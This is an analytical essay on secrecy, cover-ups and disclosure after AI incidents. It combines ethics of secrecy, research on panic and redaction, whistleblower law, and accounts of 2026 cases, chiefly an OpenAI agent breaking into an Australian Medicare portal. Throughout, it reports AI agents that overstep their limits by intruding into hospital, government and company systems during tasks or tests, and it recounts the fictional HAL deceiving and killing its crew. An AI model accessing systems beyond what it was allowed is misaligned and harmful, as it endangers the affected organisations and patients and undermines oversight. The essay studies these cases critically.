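The philosopher Sissela Bok defines keeping a secret from someone as intentionally blocking information or evidence from reaching that person. She uses "confidentiality" more narrowly, for the boundaries around secrets that people share, as a doctor and patient do, and for the process of guarding those boundaries. Richard Lee quotes both definitions in his teaching notes *Bok: Secrets vs. Lies* and *Bok on Confidentiality*. A cover-up means withholding or falsifying facts about an incident to escape blame. The invented Corvane case, in which a company's agent broke into a hospital group's booking system, could involve secrecy, confidentiality, and a cover-up.

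| | Information withheld | From whom | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Names of the 212 patients whose appointments the agent cancelled | Everyone outside the hospital and the inquiry | Permanently | Patients have a claim to privacy |
| Secrecy | The weakness through which the agent entered | The public, but not the regulator or other hospitals | Until the hospitals have closed it | Someone else could use it |
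| Cover-up | The agent's opening of 1,900 patient files | The hospital, the regulator and the patients | As long as the company can manage | The company would look worse |

Whether secrecy is a cover-up depends on its motive, which outsiders cannot observe, but they can sometimes check the other columns. Fear of imitation does not explain why a company would hide a fact from its own regulator, and a company that expects its reason for secrecy to lapse can usually say when. Motives can also be mixed or change over time. Corvane might keep the weakness secret to protect other hospitals, then stay silent after those hospitals have fixed it because the details are embarrassing. Whoever told the hospital that the agent had opened no files may not have seen the engineers' record. In that case, the assurance began as a mistake and became a cover-up when someone who knew it was false decided not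 to correct it.

Bok thought that every lie needs a justification but that not every secret does. She defended some control over secrecy because people need it to protect what they are, intend, do and own, as Lee lists in *Bok: Control Over Secrecy*. A company can appeal to its plans and property on these grounds. But it has no inner life to protect, and its secrets about an incident concern harm to other people, so it should have to give reasons where a private person would not. A 1982 Kirkus review of Bok's book *Secrets* reported her view that secrecy protects some people's liberty while impairing that of others, and that no single criterion can settle every case.

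### Testing the reasons

Companies and governments mostly give four reasons for holding back facts about an incident: someone might imitate it, victims need protection, the inquiry is unfinished, or the public might panic.

Fear of imitation can justify withholding technical details, but seldom the fact that an incident happened. A newspaper reader who learns that an agent entered a hospital's booking system has not learned how to do it. Protecting victims can justify withholding their identities and perhaps their location, but a company that gives this reason against the victims' own wishes probably has another motive. An unfinished inquiry is a good reason not to announce a cause, since early accounts are often wrong. The company can still say that it does not yet know the cause, and this reason no longer applies once the inquiry ends.

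One way to test such reasons is to ask whether the person withholding information could defend the rule in public. Immanuel Kant proposed a version of this test in 1795. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that he considered an action affecting other people's rights wrong if its maxim, the rule behind it, is incompatible with publicity. Passing the test does not prove that an action is right, and failing it does not always prove that an action is wrong if the test is applied to the details. For example, a raid on the local mafia may be perfectly just even though the police cannot announce its date without warning the suspects. The police can still announce their general rule of not giving notice of raids.

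The political theorist Dennis Thompson built on this difference between a rule and its details in his article "Democratic Secrecy" (1999). *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* attributes two arguments for secrecy to him, that it is justified when necessary and that it is justified when there is "second order publicity about first order secrecy". He and Amy Gutmann had set out what such publicity requires in an earlier book, and Sagar quotes their conditions in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*. Officials may keep a policy's details secret, but they may not hide the policy itself or the fact that they are withholding details. Citizens must be able to decide in advance whether the policy is justified and to review the details afterwards.

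Software security already has a roughly similar rule. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' programs, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, so everyone knows when the secrecy will end. A developer could adopt a similar rule for disclosing the route an agent took. Rules protecting victims or an unfinished inquiry would be just as acceptable if they named an end point, but a rule letting companies hide whatever would embarrass them would not be. A rule that let officials hide whatever might cause panic would defeat itself, because once it was announced, nobody could be reassured by an official who said that all was well.

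Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, would not have accepted the test. He argued that an action that would otherwise be wrong may be right if done in secret, and that this opinion should itself be kept comparatively secret. An official who believes that people cannot cope with bad news, or with knowing that officials think so, reasons as Sidgwick did. But such an official might be wrong about the public, and nobody outside could point out the mistake.

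Sagar's objection is more practical. Nobody can publicly calculate how much harm a disclosure would do without revealing the information, so the task falls to the executive, even though the executive is the party under suspicion. Even giving a reason for secrecy may reveal too much, so the reasons tend to become very general. For half a century, American governments refused to publish even general information about the intelligence budget, saying it would expose "sources and methods". The Blog of the APA (2026) similarly doubts that an appeal to necessity makes secrecy a legitimate use of democratic authority, since people cannot hold officials to account for things they do not know about.

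The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a partial answer to Sagar. American agencies sometimes give a "Glomar response", refusing to confirm or deny that a document exists. A government could still publish and debate a rule for when agencies may do this, as long as somebody checks how they use it. So a rule can be defensible even when its uses stay hidden, but this does not settle whether a particular use falls under the rule. For Sagar, having a committee do the checking does not fully solve the problem, because citizens cannot see whether a committee that works in secret is doing its job.

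Sagar's argument applies only partly to AI incidents. He wrote about intelligence work, where a secret may stay dangerous for decades and nobody can set a date for releasing it. A weakness in a hospital's booking system stops being dangerous once the hospital fixes it. Most secrets about AI incidents could therefore come out within months, and people could then judge whether the company had been honest about its reasons for secrecy. The exceptions are incidents that reveal a capability nobody can defend against, and those that involve military or intelligence systems.

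### Whether the public would panic

The argument that officials should withhold news to prevent panic depends on four claims, which its defenders rarely state separately: the news would frighten people, frightened people would panic, the panic would do more harm than ignorance, and secrecy would prevent the panic.

People might well be frightened, and with good reason if the danger is real, but most of what sociologists have found suggests that they would not panic. Enrico Quarantelli, who later co-founded the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University, studied survivors' accounts for "The Nature and Conditions of Panic" (1954). He defined panic as a loss of self-control followed by flight in which people disregard others and their own best course. He found that it was rare and occurred only when people believed they might be trapped, felt powerless and thought they could depend on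 nobody else. Later disaster research mostly supported his findings. Even in the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, most people below the impact zones walked down the stairs in good order, and many helped strangers.

Much of this research concerns fires, earthquakes and explosions, which people can see and often run from. People cannot see an AI agent spreading through computer networks, and they may well feel powerless against it. But the kind of flight Quarantelli described seems unlikely, because there is no closing exit for a crowd to rush towards. This is an inference, as nobody has observed how a population behaves during a large AI emergency.

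However, people can cause harm without panicking. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. The advice covered a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left the area. The evacuation was orderly, and leaving was reasonable because officials were contradicting one another. In an AI emergency, the closest equivalent might be a bank run. A depositor who hears that an AI agent has entered her bank's payment system may calmly and sensibly withdraw her savings, and the bank may fail if enough others do the same.

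That is a better argument for withholding than the one about panic, and it leads to a rule that legislators can publish. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation lets a bank delay releasing sensitive information to preserve financial stability, but only if a regulator consents and the bank can keep the information confidential. The rule doesn't permit anyone to lie, and citizens can read it and vote for people who would change it.

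The claim that silence would prevent the harm is probably the weakest of the four. A secret known to a developer, its customers and several agencies may not last a week, and people who then hear it as a rumour will have no instructions to follow and less reason to believe what officials tell them next. If an agent were still cancelling appointments at a hospital, keeping patients calm by not telling them would leave them unaware that they should phone to confirm theirs.

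"Elites and Panic" (2008), by Lee Clarke and Caron Chess, draws on their research into the 2001 anthrax letters to examine panic among people in power as well as the public. It describes how elites may fear that the public will panic, may cause a panic, and may panic themselves. An official who panics can do more harm than a frightened citizen can, for example by withholding a warning that people would have used sensibly, or by ordering a widely used system offline because of a rumour. The paper does not show how often this happens, and panic is as hard to identify in an official as in a crowd. Still, anyone who defends secrecy as a way to prevent public panic should also consider the risk that the officials keeping the secret are acting out of fear.

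### Three stories about hiding a machine's failure

In Isaac Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot" (1947), researchers at a military base in space work near radiation that is harmless to them in small doses but ruins robots' brains. The robots keep rushing in to rescue them because the First Law forbids every robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The government has the manufacturer, US Robots, build a few robots without the clause about inaction. After an angry researcher tells one of these to get lost, it hides among 62 normal robots of the same design.

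The reason for the secrecy is political. Many people on Earth oppose robots, and the government has always defended them by saying that the First Law is unbreakable. Publishing the change would show that this is no longer true. The secrecy therefore fails the publicity test, because no government could defend a rule that let it weaken a safeguard while citing that safeguard to voters. The secrecy also makes the emergency worse. To hide the modified robots, the manufacturer leaves serial numbers off the whole model and orders the altered ones never to reveal what they are, so nobody can pick out the missing robot. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, learns of the modification only when the base needs her to find that robot. She sees at once that a robot free to stand by while someone is in danger might find a way to kill.

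In *2010*, Peter Hyams's 1984 film of a novel by Arthur C. Clarke, Dr Chandra learns why HAL 9000, the computer he designed, killed most of the crew of the spaceship Discovery in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Officials in Washington had ordered HAL to hide the purpose of the mission from the two men running the ship. HAL's basic function was to process information without distorting or concealing it, and it broke down trying to obey the order as well. Heywood Floyd, an official, denies having known about the order. The secrecy that led to the deaths begins in the earlier film with a form of the panic argument, when Floyd defends a false rumour of an epidemic at a Moon base on the ground that the truth, the discovery of an alien object, could cause "cultural shock and social disorientation".

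HAL's breakdown is fictional and doesn't show that real AI systems fail when told to keep a secret. Officials may have kept the two astronauts in the dark because the men were in contact with Earth, and even gave a television interview during the voyage, so they might have given the secret away. But officials could have told the two men and ordered them to keep quiet, instead of having the machine on which their lives depended deceive them. Late in *2010*, the crew needs HAL's help with a manoeuvre that will destroy Discovery, and they mislead it about the danger. HAL cooperates after Chandra tells it the truth. This outcome, like the failure of secrecy in Asimov's story, was the writer's choice.

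The last episode of the television comedy *Silicon Valley* (2019) is harder to judge, because its characters have a good reason to conceal the danger. The company Pied Piper is about to launch a new kind of internet when its founders discover that the AI running it has learned to break encryption. Releasing the product would expose everything from private messages to the controls of weapons. They sabotage the launch, which fails when customers' phones emit a sound that attracts rats, and they never explain why. If they cancelled the product and gave the reason, other engineers would know that such an AI was possible and would try to build it.

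In this rare case, fear of imitation is a reason to hide the bare fact as well as the details. The founders also falsify what happened, but they accept the ridicule and lose their company. Because they escape no blame, the deception is not a cover-up in the sense used here. One could even publicly defend their rule that a developer may hide why it withdrew a product if the reason alone would help others to repeat the danger. But few people would agree to that rule unless the developer had to tell someone, such as a government institute able to check the claim and prepare defences. The founders tell no one, so a handful of people decide for everybody that the danger is real and that nobody else will find it. The chief executive also keeps a copy of the code on a drive, which he cannot find ten years later.

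### What redactions and rumours do to belief

Redaction, or blacking out parts of a document, is a familiar compromise between secrecy and openness. *Classified or Coverup?*, by Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues, tested how it affects belief in a conspiracy theory about TWA Flight 800, which exploded shortly after leaving New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Official investigators blamed a fuel tank explosion, but some people believe that the US Navy accidentally shot the plane down and that the government is hiding it.

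In 2014, the researchers recruited 2,524 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. All of them read a short, balanced account of the dispute. One group then read three government documents supporting the official explanation. Another read the same documents with black boxes added over blank space, so that they appeared to hide something. A control group read old recipes instead. Everyone then rated five statements, such as that the government was covering up the true cause. The researchers averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 meant the strongest belief in a conspiracy.

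They repeated the experiment in 2015 with 2,515 new participants. This time, they told those who saw the black boxes that the government had redacted the information to protect aviation safety and national security.

| Documents read | Average belief, 2014 | Believers, 2014 | Average belief, 2015 | Believers, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (recipes) | 2.60 | 26% | 2.64 | 29% |
| With fake redactions | 2.52 | 24% | 2.50 | 24% |
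| Without redactions | 2.32 | 18% | 2.35 | 20% |

("Believers" are people whose average answer was above the midpoint of the scale.)

Fake redactions raised belief by 0.20 points in the first experiment (2014) and 0.15 in the second (2015), compared with identical text without them. These effects are small on a six-point scale but large relative to how much the documents reduced belief. In 2014, the complete documents lowered belief by 0.28 points compared with the recipes, and the redactions cancelled about 70% of that reduction. In 2015 they cancelled about half. The two effects differ by only about 0.05 points, well within what chance could produce, and the experiments took place more than a year apart, so the results don't show that the stated reason for the redactions made them less harmful.

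In both years, people who read redacted documents were slightly less suspicious on average than those who read a recipe and saw no documents, although only the second year's difference was statistically significant. These results give an agency no reason to publish nothing instead of a redacted report. Nyhan and colleagues had also expected the redaction boxes to have more influence on people inclined to believe in conspiracies, but found no such difference.

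The results should carry over to AI incidents in direction, though perhaps not in size. A reader who sees redactions in a developer's report may conclude, as these readers apparently did, that the company has something to hide. The effect could be larger, since a company has a commercial motive that an accident investigator lacks, and real redactions can remove evidence that would have persuaded someone. It could be smaller, because most people will read a news story about the report and never see the redactions. Nyhan and colleagues expected news coverage that emphasized the redactions to strengthen the reaction, but they did not test this.

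A more important difference is that the experiment used a case with no credible evidence of official misconduct, so any increase in suspicion made readers' beliefs less accurate. If Corvane blacked out the passage about the 1,900 files, readers who suspected a cover-up would be right. Developers should not use the study as a guide to avoiding suspicion they deserve.

Suspicion of one institution can also spread to others. *How exposure to conspiracy theories can reduce trust in government* (Einstein and Glick, 2015) reports an experiment using a claim by Jack Welch, a former head of General Electric, that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had manipulated unemployment figures for political reasons before the 2012 election. Some participants read a news article that included both the claim and a calm rebuttal from a credible source. Compared with people who had not read the article, they then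 expressed less trust in a range of government institutions, including some that had no part in producing the figures. There was no such drop in trust among participants who were first asked whether they believed the claim, perhaps because the question made them stop and think.

The effect seems to depend on the political climate. In *Cynicism, Conspiracies, and Contemporaneous Conditions Moderating Experimental Treatment Effects*, also from 2015, Einstein and Glick compared their January 2013 results with a repeat of the experiment that May, when the Obama administration faced several unrelated scandals. Among those who read the article and answered a question about it, the share who thought the figures were manipulated rose from about 30% to nearly 50%. The article no longer reduced trust in government, apparently because trust had already fallen. The May figure comes from only 102 readers,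 and the January and May groups may have differed in other ways, although two separate January samples had given almost identical results.

Invernizzi and Mohamed (2022), in *Trust Nobody*, give a reason for caution about assuming that distrust spreads widely. They showed some of their 2,089 American participants a video suggesting that the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris was no accident. The video lowered trust in sources of information, such as the media and universities, by about 1.7 points out of 100. It also lowered people's ratings of the accuracy of a news article they read next by about 16 points. Trust in political institutions such as the FBI and the Supreme Court fell by less than a point, which was not statistically significant, though the researchers could not rule out a real effect.

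None of these experiments involved a company or a proven cover-up. They make it plausible that an accusation against one AI developer would somewhat reduce trust in its regulator, particularly if people saw the two as close. But nobody has shown that distrust spreads from a company to a government agency or to rival developers. The repetition in May 2013 may be the best guide to 2026. After a summer in which several developers admitted to break-ins by their agents, people may find the next accusation easier to believe, whether or not it is true.

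### Leaks and the people who make them

When a company or government will not disclose a cover-up, an insider may leak it. Sagar calls this "circumvention" and notes that newspapers relying on leaks, rather than courts or committees, revealed the secret surveillance and detention programmes of the early 2000s. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the public also learns from a leak what a developer has been hiding.

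Readers cannot check an anonymous source, so they must trust the leaker and the journalist as they would otherwise trust the official. Sagar's example is Judith Miller of *The New York Times*, whose anonymously sourced articles about Iraqi weapons helped make the case for war. Other journalists later exposed how weak her sources were, and Sagar sees some hope in such competition. He also objects that leakers make a decision that citizens entrusted to elected officials. This objection is much weaker against someone who leaks from an AI company, because voters never gave the company authority to decide what the public may know.

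Contracts have been the main obstacle to AI employees speaking out. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreements also barred staff from disclosing that the agreements existed, which violates Gutmann and Thompson's condition that the fact of secrecy must not itself be secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had refused to sign and expected to lose equity that made up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. *Vox* then published company documents with such terms, some of which bore his signature. Within days, OpenAI told former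 employees that it would not enforce the agreements.

OpenAI's threat may have kept former employees quiet even if the company never carried it out, and outsiders would not notice when someone stayed silent to protect her savings. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop agreements that prevent criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that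 worried them were not yet illegal.

By 2026, legislators had met part of that request. California's SB 53, in force since January, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Employees may report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to responsible people inside the company, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. But the act protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it does not protect them if they speak to a newspaper. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025, would cover contractors as well.

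European law goes further in protecting disclosures to the press. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who go public if they have reported a breach to the authorities and nobody has acted in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. This is close to the letter's last request, but the directive covers only breaches of the law.

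An engineer at Corvane who knew about the 1,900 files would get little help from SB 53. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage, and the intrusion at the hospital fell far short of that. In California, she would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who tell a government agency about a suspected breach of any statute. In the EU, she could invoke the directive because it also covers data protection.

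She might still say nothing, and the lack of reports would then look like good news. Sagar recounts an exchange from the US Senate's inquiry into intelligence on Iraq. An interviewer for the committee said the committee had heard of analysts who felt political pressure but could not find any. Richard Kerr, a former intelligence official, suggested that they might be "wiser than to come talk to you".

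## Disclosure by companies and governments after an incident

Disclosure here means that the people in charge tell the affected parties, regulators or the public about an incident themselves, which removes an insider's reason to leak. Disclosures differ in who speaks first, to whom, how soon and how fully, and a company can do well on one of these and badly on another. Corvane, the invented developer, was the first to speak publicly about its agent's intrusion at a hospital group, but did so three months late and had given the hospital a false account of the patient files. The best documented real case is the breach of an Australian Medicare website in June 2026, because the government later published its own emails about it.

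### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

Services Australia is the government agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It also had a separate portal where researchers could look up Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened there from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled these documents in parliament on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman.

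Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Nobody at Services Australia noticed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, in a review of billions of past training and test runs that the company began after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

At 2.42 am on 10 September, the team emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The team reported a "security vulnerability", described what the model had done on the server, and said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. It also offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

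The agency's staff found the email almost 36 hours later, at 2.12 pm on 11 September, during a daily check of the inbox. After the weekend, they began testing on Monday whether the weakness was real, and they confirmed it on Tuesday. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

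Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the breach on 24 September, Australian time, from New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also examine why government systems had missed the breach. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) quotes him as also calling the way the company notified the government "unacceptable".

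OpenAI apologised in a blog post on 29 September, as SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports. A week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in person to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We also should have handled our response better." Jo Briskey, who chairs the committee, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

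After an OpenAI agent hacked a Medicare web portal, Australia's Prime Minister complained most about how long OpenAI had waited to disclose the incident and whom it had told, rather than about the damage. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the impact as "relatively minor," according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Australians had already experienced much worse breaches, including one in 2022 at the health insurer Medibank that exposed the data of about 9.7 million people.

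### Whose delay it was

Ninety-seven days passed between the breach and Albanese's announcement. The company and the government were each responsible for part of that time.

| Period | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record (19 June to 12 August) | 54 | Probably nobody |
| Internal record to email (12 August to 10 September) | 29 | OpenAI's security team |
| Email to the Prime Minister's office (10 to 19 September) | 9 | OpenAI and, from 11 September, Services Australia |
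| Prime Minister's office to the public (19 to 24 September) | 5 | OpenAI and several parts of the government |

(OpenAI recorded the breach by 12 August and perhaps earlier, so the first period may be shorter and the second longer.)

Only the 29 days after OpenAI knew about the incident were clearly a decision by the company to wait. During the first 54 days, the evidence was in its own records but nobody had read it, which was a serious failure of monitoring rather than a failure to disclose. The government then took 14 days, about half as long as OpenAI.

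OpenAI shares the blame for some of those 14 days because it sent its report to a public tip-off address. Such an address presumably receives many mistaken reports, so staff check each one before escalating it. The wording probably added to the delay. An email about a "security vulnerability" in the agency's server sounds like a message from a helpful researcher, and Services Australia's staff treated it as one and set about confirming the weakness. If the subject line had said that OpenAI's AI agent had broken into the agency's system, the email might have reached a minister's office the same day.

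OpenAI had a much better opportunity to raise the breach in early September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles, but Altman did not mention it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that Kwon told the committee Altman had not known of the breach, although others in the company had. If so, the news had not reached Altman after about three weeks, whereas it took nine days to move through the Australian government.

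The government had a good reason not to announce the breach at once, because its staff were still repairing the portal and an announcement might have drawn other intruders to it. But the messages also show that government staffers worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before Canberra was ready. They may have wanted the minister to be able to tell callers whether their records were safe, and they may also have wanted to be the first to say who was at fault. Services Australia also had a reputation to protect, because it had run the unlawful Robodebt scheme of automated welfare debts, partly under an earlier name.

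It did not matter to the public whether OpenAI or the government spoke first, as long as one of them did. The possibility that OpenAI would publish pressured the government to hurry, and the government's anger later pressured OpenAI to explain itself. Two parties that both know about an incident and do not trust each other are less likely to keep it quiet than a single party would be.

### Waiting for the facts

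Kwon explained the 29 days to the committee by saying that OpenAI had wanted "to understand more of the facts" before it contacted the affected organisations, Information Age reported. He then disavowed waiting as a policy, saying the company had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

His first position has some merit, because early accounts are sometimes wrong. When the government announced the breach, Marles said that the agent's dealings with three other government websites appeared to be "entirely normal" and had involved only public information. One of those websites belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and documents tabled in November show that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the institute shortly before it turned to the Medicare portal. By the hearing on 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that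 its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites. Marles may have repeated in good faith what officials had told him, but his reassurance held for less than two weeks.

A company that reports every suspicion will also raise false alarms. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and by October it had notified more than 100 organisations around the world. If it had notified each of them at the first odd log entry, many would have wasted time investigating intrusions that had not happened.

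These points are reasons not to tell the public too early, but they are much weaker reasons not to tell the organisation that the agent broke into. Services Australia held the portal's records, so OpenAI could have sought the facts it said it lacked by notifying the agency. The agency could also repair the portal, which OpenAI could not. The weakness was still there when agency staff tested it in September, so for at least 29 days OpenAI knew of a way into a government system that anyone else might have found and used. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" at all without the company's email.

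Kwon also told the committee that when OpenAI learned of the Australian breaches, "we were trying to come up with a standard to apply". This explains the events better than waiting for facts does, because a company that is only waiting for facts has already decided to speak. Without a standard, OpenAI would not yet have decided whether to speak or whose job it was, which would explain why the news had not reached Altman. Kwon said that a law could settle such questions, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome a duty to report.

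Partial notice can mislead, depending on its wording. "We have no evidence that anyone's records were opened" can mean that engineers checked every record or that they have hardly started. A useful early notice therefore states what the company has checked, what it has not, and when it will write again. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that OpenAI now promises to notify the relevant parties immediately and to update them regularly. That would meet part of the standard, but the public would still have to hear from somebody else, since Kwon's lesson was about affected organisations and governments.

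Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company would notify the authorities of such a breach "within a matter of days, or sooner". Pearlman took this as an apparent dig at OpenAI. Anthropic took nearly twelve weeks to disclose its model's murder tip to the Philadelphia police. That delay is compatible with Orr's statement if Anthropic found the tip late, because the promised period begins only when somebody notices the incident. Such promises are therefore worth less than they seem unless the company also says how often it checks for incidents.

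### Cruise, which spoke quickly and left something out

An earlier disclosure, about a driverless taxi in San Francisco, had nearly the opposite faults. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of the taxi, which was operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

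Cruise met regulators the next day. Its staff already knew about the dragging but did not mention it. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to examine its conduct, the staff played a video of the crash and relied on it to show what had happened, and a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the end clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the department the whole video.

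On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to operate driverless cars. The chief executive resigned in November. A year later, Cruise admitted that it had given federal investigators a false report that omitted the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards government, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive the regulators.

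The omission was not the only reason Cruise lost its permits, because the department also judged the cars unsafe. It might have suspended the permits even if it had heard the full story on 3 October, since a car that drives off with a person underneath it is alarming however candidly the company describes it. But Cruise began with an unusually good defence, that another driver had caused the collision and fled, and few people were interested in it once the omission came out.

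Cruise's failure of disclosure was worse than OpenAI's, even though Cruise spoke within a day and OpenAI took at least 29 days. Cruise knew the decisive fact and left it out of its account, whereas OpenAI had incomplete knowledge and used that as a reason for silence. A regulator who discovers an omission like Cruise's has to recheck everything else the company has said, and will want to check whatever it says next. In the terms used by Mayer and colleagues, Cruise damaged its integrity. OpenAI's delay may have damaged its integrity too, but the cause could also have been disorganisation, which is a fault of ability.

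An early notice saying "we don't yet know whether the car moved after the impact" would have been honest only from a company that did not know. Cruise did know, so the notice would have been a lie. The advice to disclose partial information therefore works only when people share everything they know so far.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Three other large developers disclosed incidents in the summer of 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic said that its models had accessed the systems of three real organisations during testing. *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, a Fox Business report on OpenAI, also mentions the case. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April. Meta disclosed a breach in August. Google confirmed an incident only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

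By the usual measure, Anthropic and Meta spoke first and Google did not. The difference is real but smaller than it looks. Orr told the Australian committee that Anthropic had been investigating since an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face. By late July, then, journalists and legislators were already asking every developer whether its agents had done anything similar. A company that stayed silent ran a growing risk of being found out, which gave Anthropic more reason to volunteer its cases.

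After the Hugging Face attack, US members of Congress Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that, according to Ryan, the company had refused to answer. By that date, OpenAI's security team had had the Medicare breach on record for almost four weeks. It is not public whether the company refused before or after the breach was recorded, but a company with a general policy of not answering such questions will also refuse when it does know of similar cases.

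Disclosing an incident first also does not ensure that a company discloses it fully. In a later letter, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar complained that the Hugging Face incident was "far larger than your initial disclosures suggested". Readers of a first disclosure cannot know how much is missing, but they can check whether the company describes how it searched. Because Anthropic gave a count of more than 141,000 reviewed test runs, an outsider can ask how many runs it had not reviewed and what would have counted as a case. "We found three incidents" on its own gives readers little information, because a company that looked in only one place could say the same.

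Google's confirmation may have been as accurate as Anthropic's announcement, but it gives the public less information about incidents that remain unreported. A company's silence about other incidents is weak evidence that there are none if it discloses what it finds, but not if it confirms only what a newspaper has already found. Google may have been about to publish when the newspaper called, as companies sometimes are. People could have checked this if Google had published a rule on when it discloses incidents.

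### When a government is the victim

Governments that criticise developers for slow reports also have their own incidents to disclose. On Friday 27 November 2026, somebody attacked the systems of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The following Monday, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that the speed and nature of the activity indicated an attack "enabled using AI tools", according to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026). The department had taken down some online services as a precaution, and the government insisted that welfare and pension payments were unaffected.

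Canada took longer to disclose its incident but eventually gave more detail. On 30 November its Treasury Board announced that the government had detected what looked like AI-enabled hacking of its networks "over the past several weeks". The next day the defence minister, David McGuinty, refused to say when the attacks had happened or whether anyone had obtained Canadians' personal data. AM800 CKLW's *More than 125,000 files compromised in Global Affairs cyberattack* (2026) reports that, the same day, the foreign minister said roughly 125,000 documents and 4,600 people and organisations had been affected in one system. Her department had already contacted all of those people and organisations directly.

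Neither government could reasonably have published everything, because both were dealing with a human attacker who might read the announcement. OpenAI did not have that problem with its own agent. Telling the people affected before the newspapers, as Canada did, is also better than the reverse. Still, two ministers in one cabinet gave very different amounts of information on the same day, and a listener who heard only McGuinty would have suspected the worst. Burnham's account reached the public within three days, but it was mostly reassurance that outsiders could not check.

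In the same appearance, Burnham called for an international agreement under which developers would be "open about what they know and quick to report incidents", in the words of 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. His four guardrails included no matching duty for governments. Citizens may need that duty more, because a government that hides an attack on its own ministry is often the only party that knows about it, while a developer hiding an incident has to fear its regulator, competitors and victims.

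### Experiments on breaking one's own bad news

Companies often ask whether disclosure will help or hurt them, a question psychologists have studied for decades under the name "stealing thunder". In mock trials, jurors tend to hold a defendant's criminal record against them less when the defence lawyer mentions it before the prosecution can.

Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen applied the idea to organisations in *Stealing Thunder* (2005). Participants who learned of a crisis from the organisation itself, rather than from a third party, found the organisation more credible and thought the crisis was less severe. Finding it more credible is reasonable, since owning up is some evidence of honesty. Judging the crisis less severe is harder to defend, because a leak of patient data, for example, is just as bad whoever announces it. A rise in trust after a self-disclosure may therefore be partly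 deserved and partly based on underestimating the harm.

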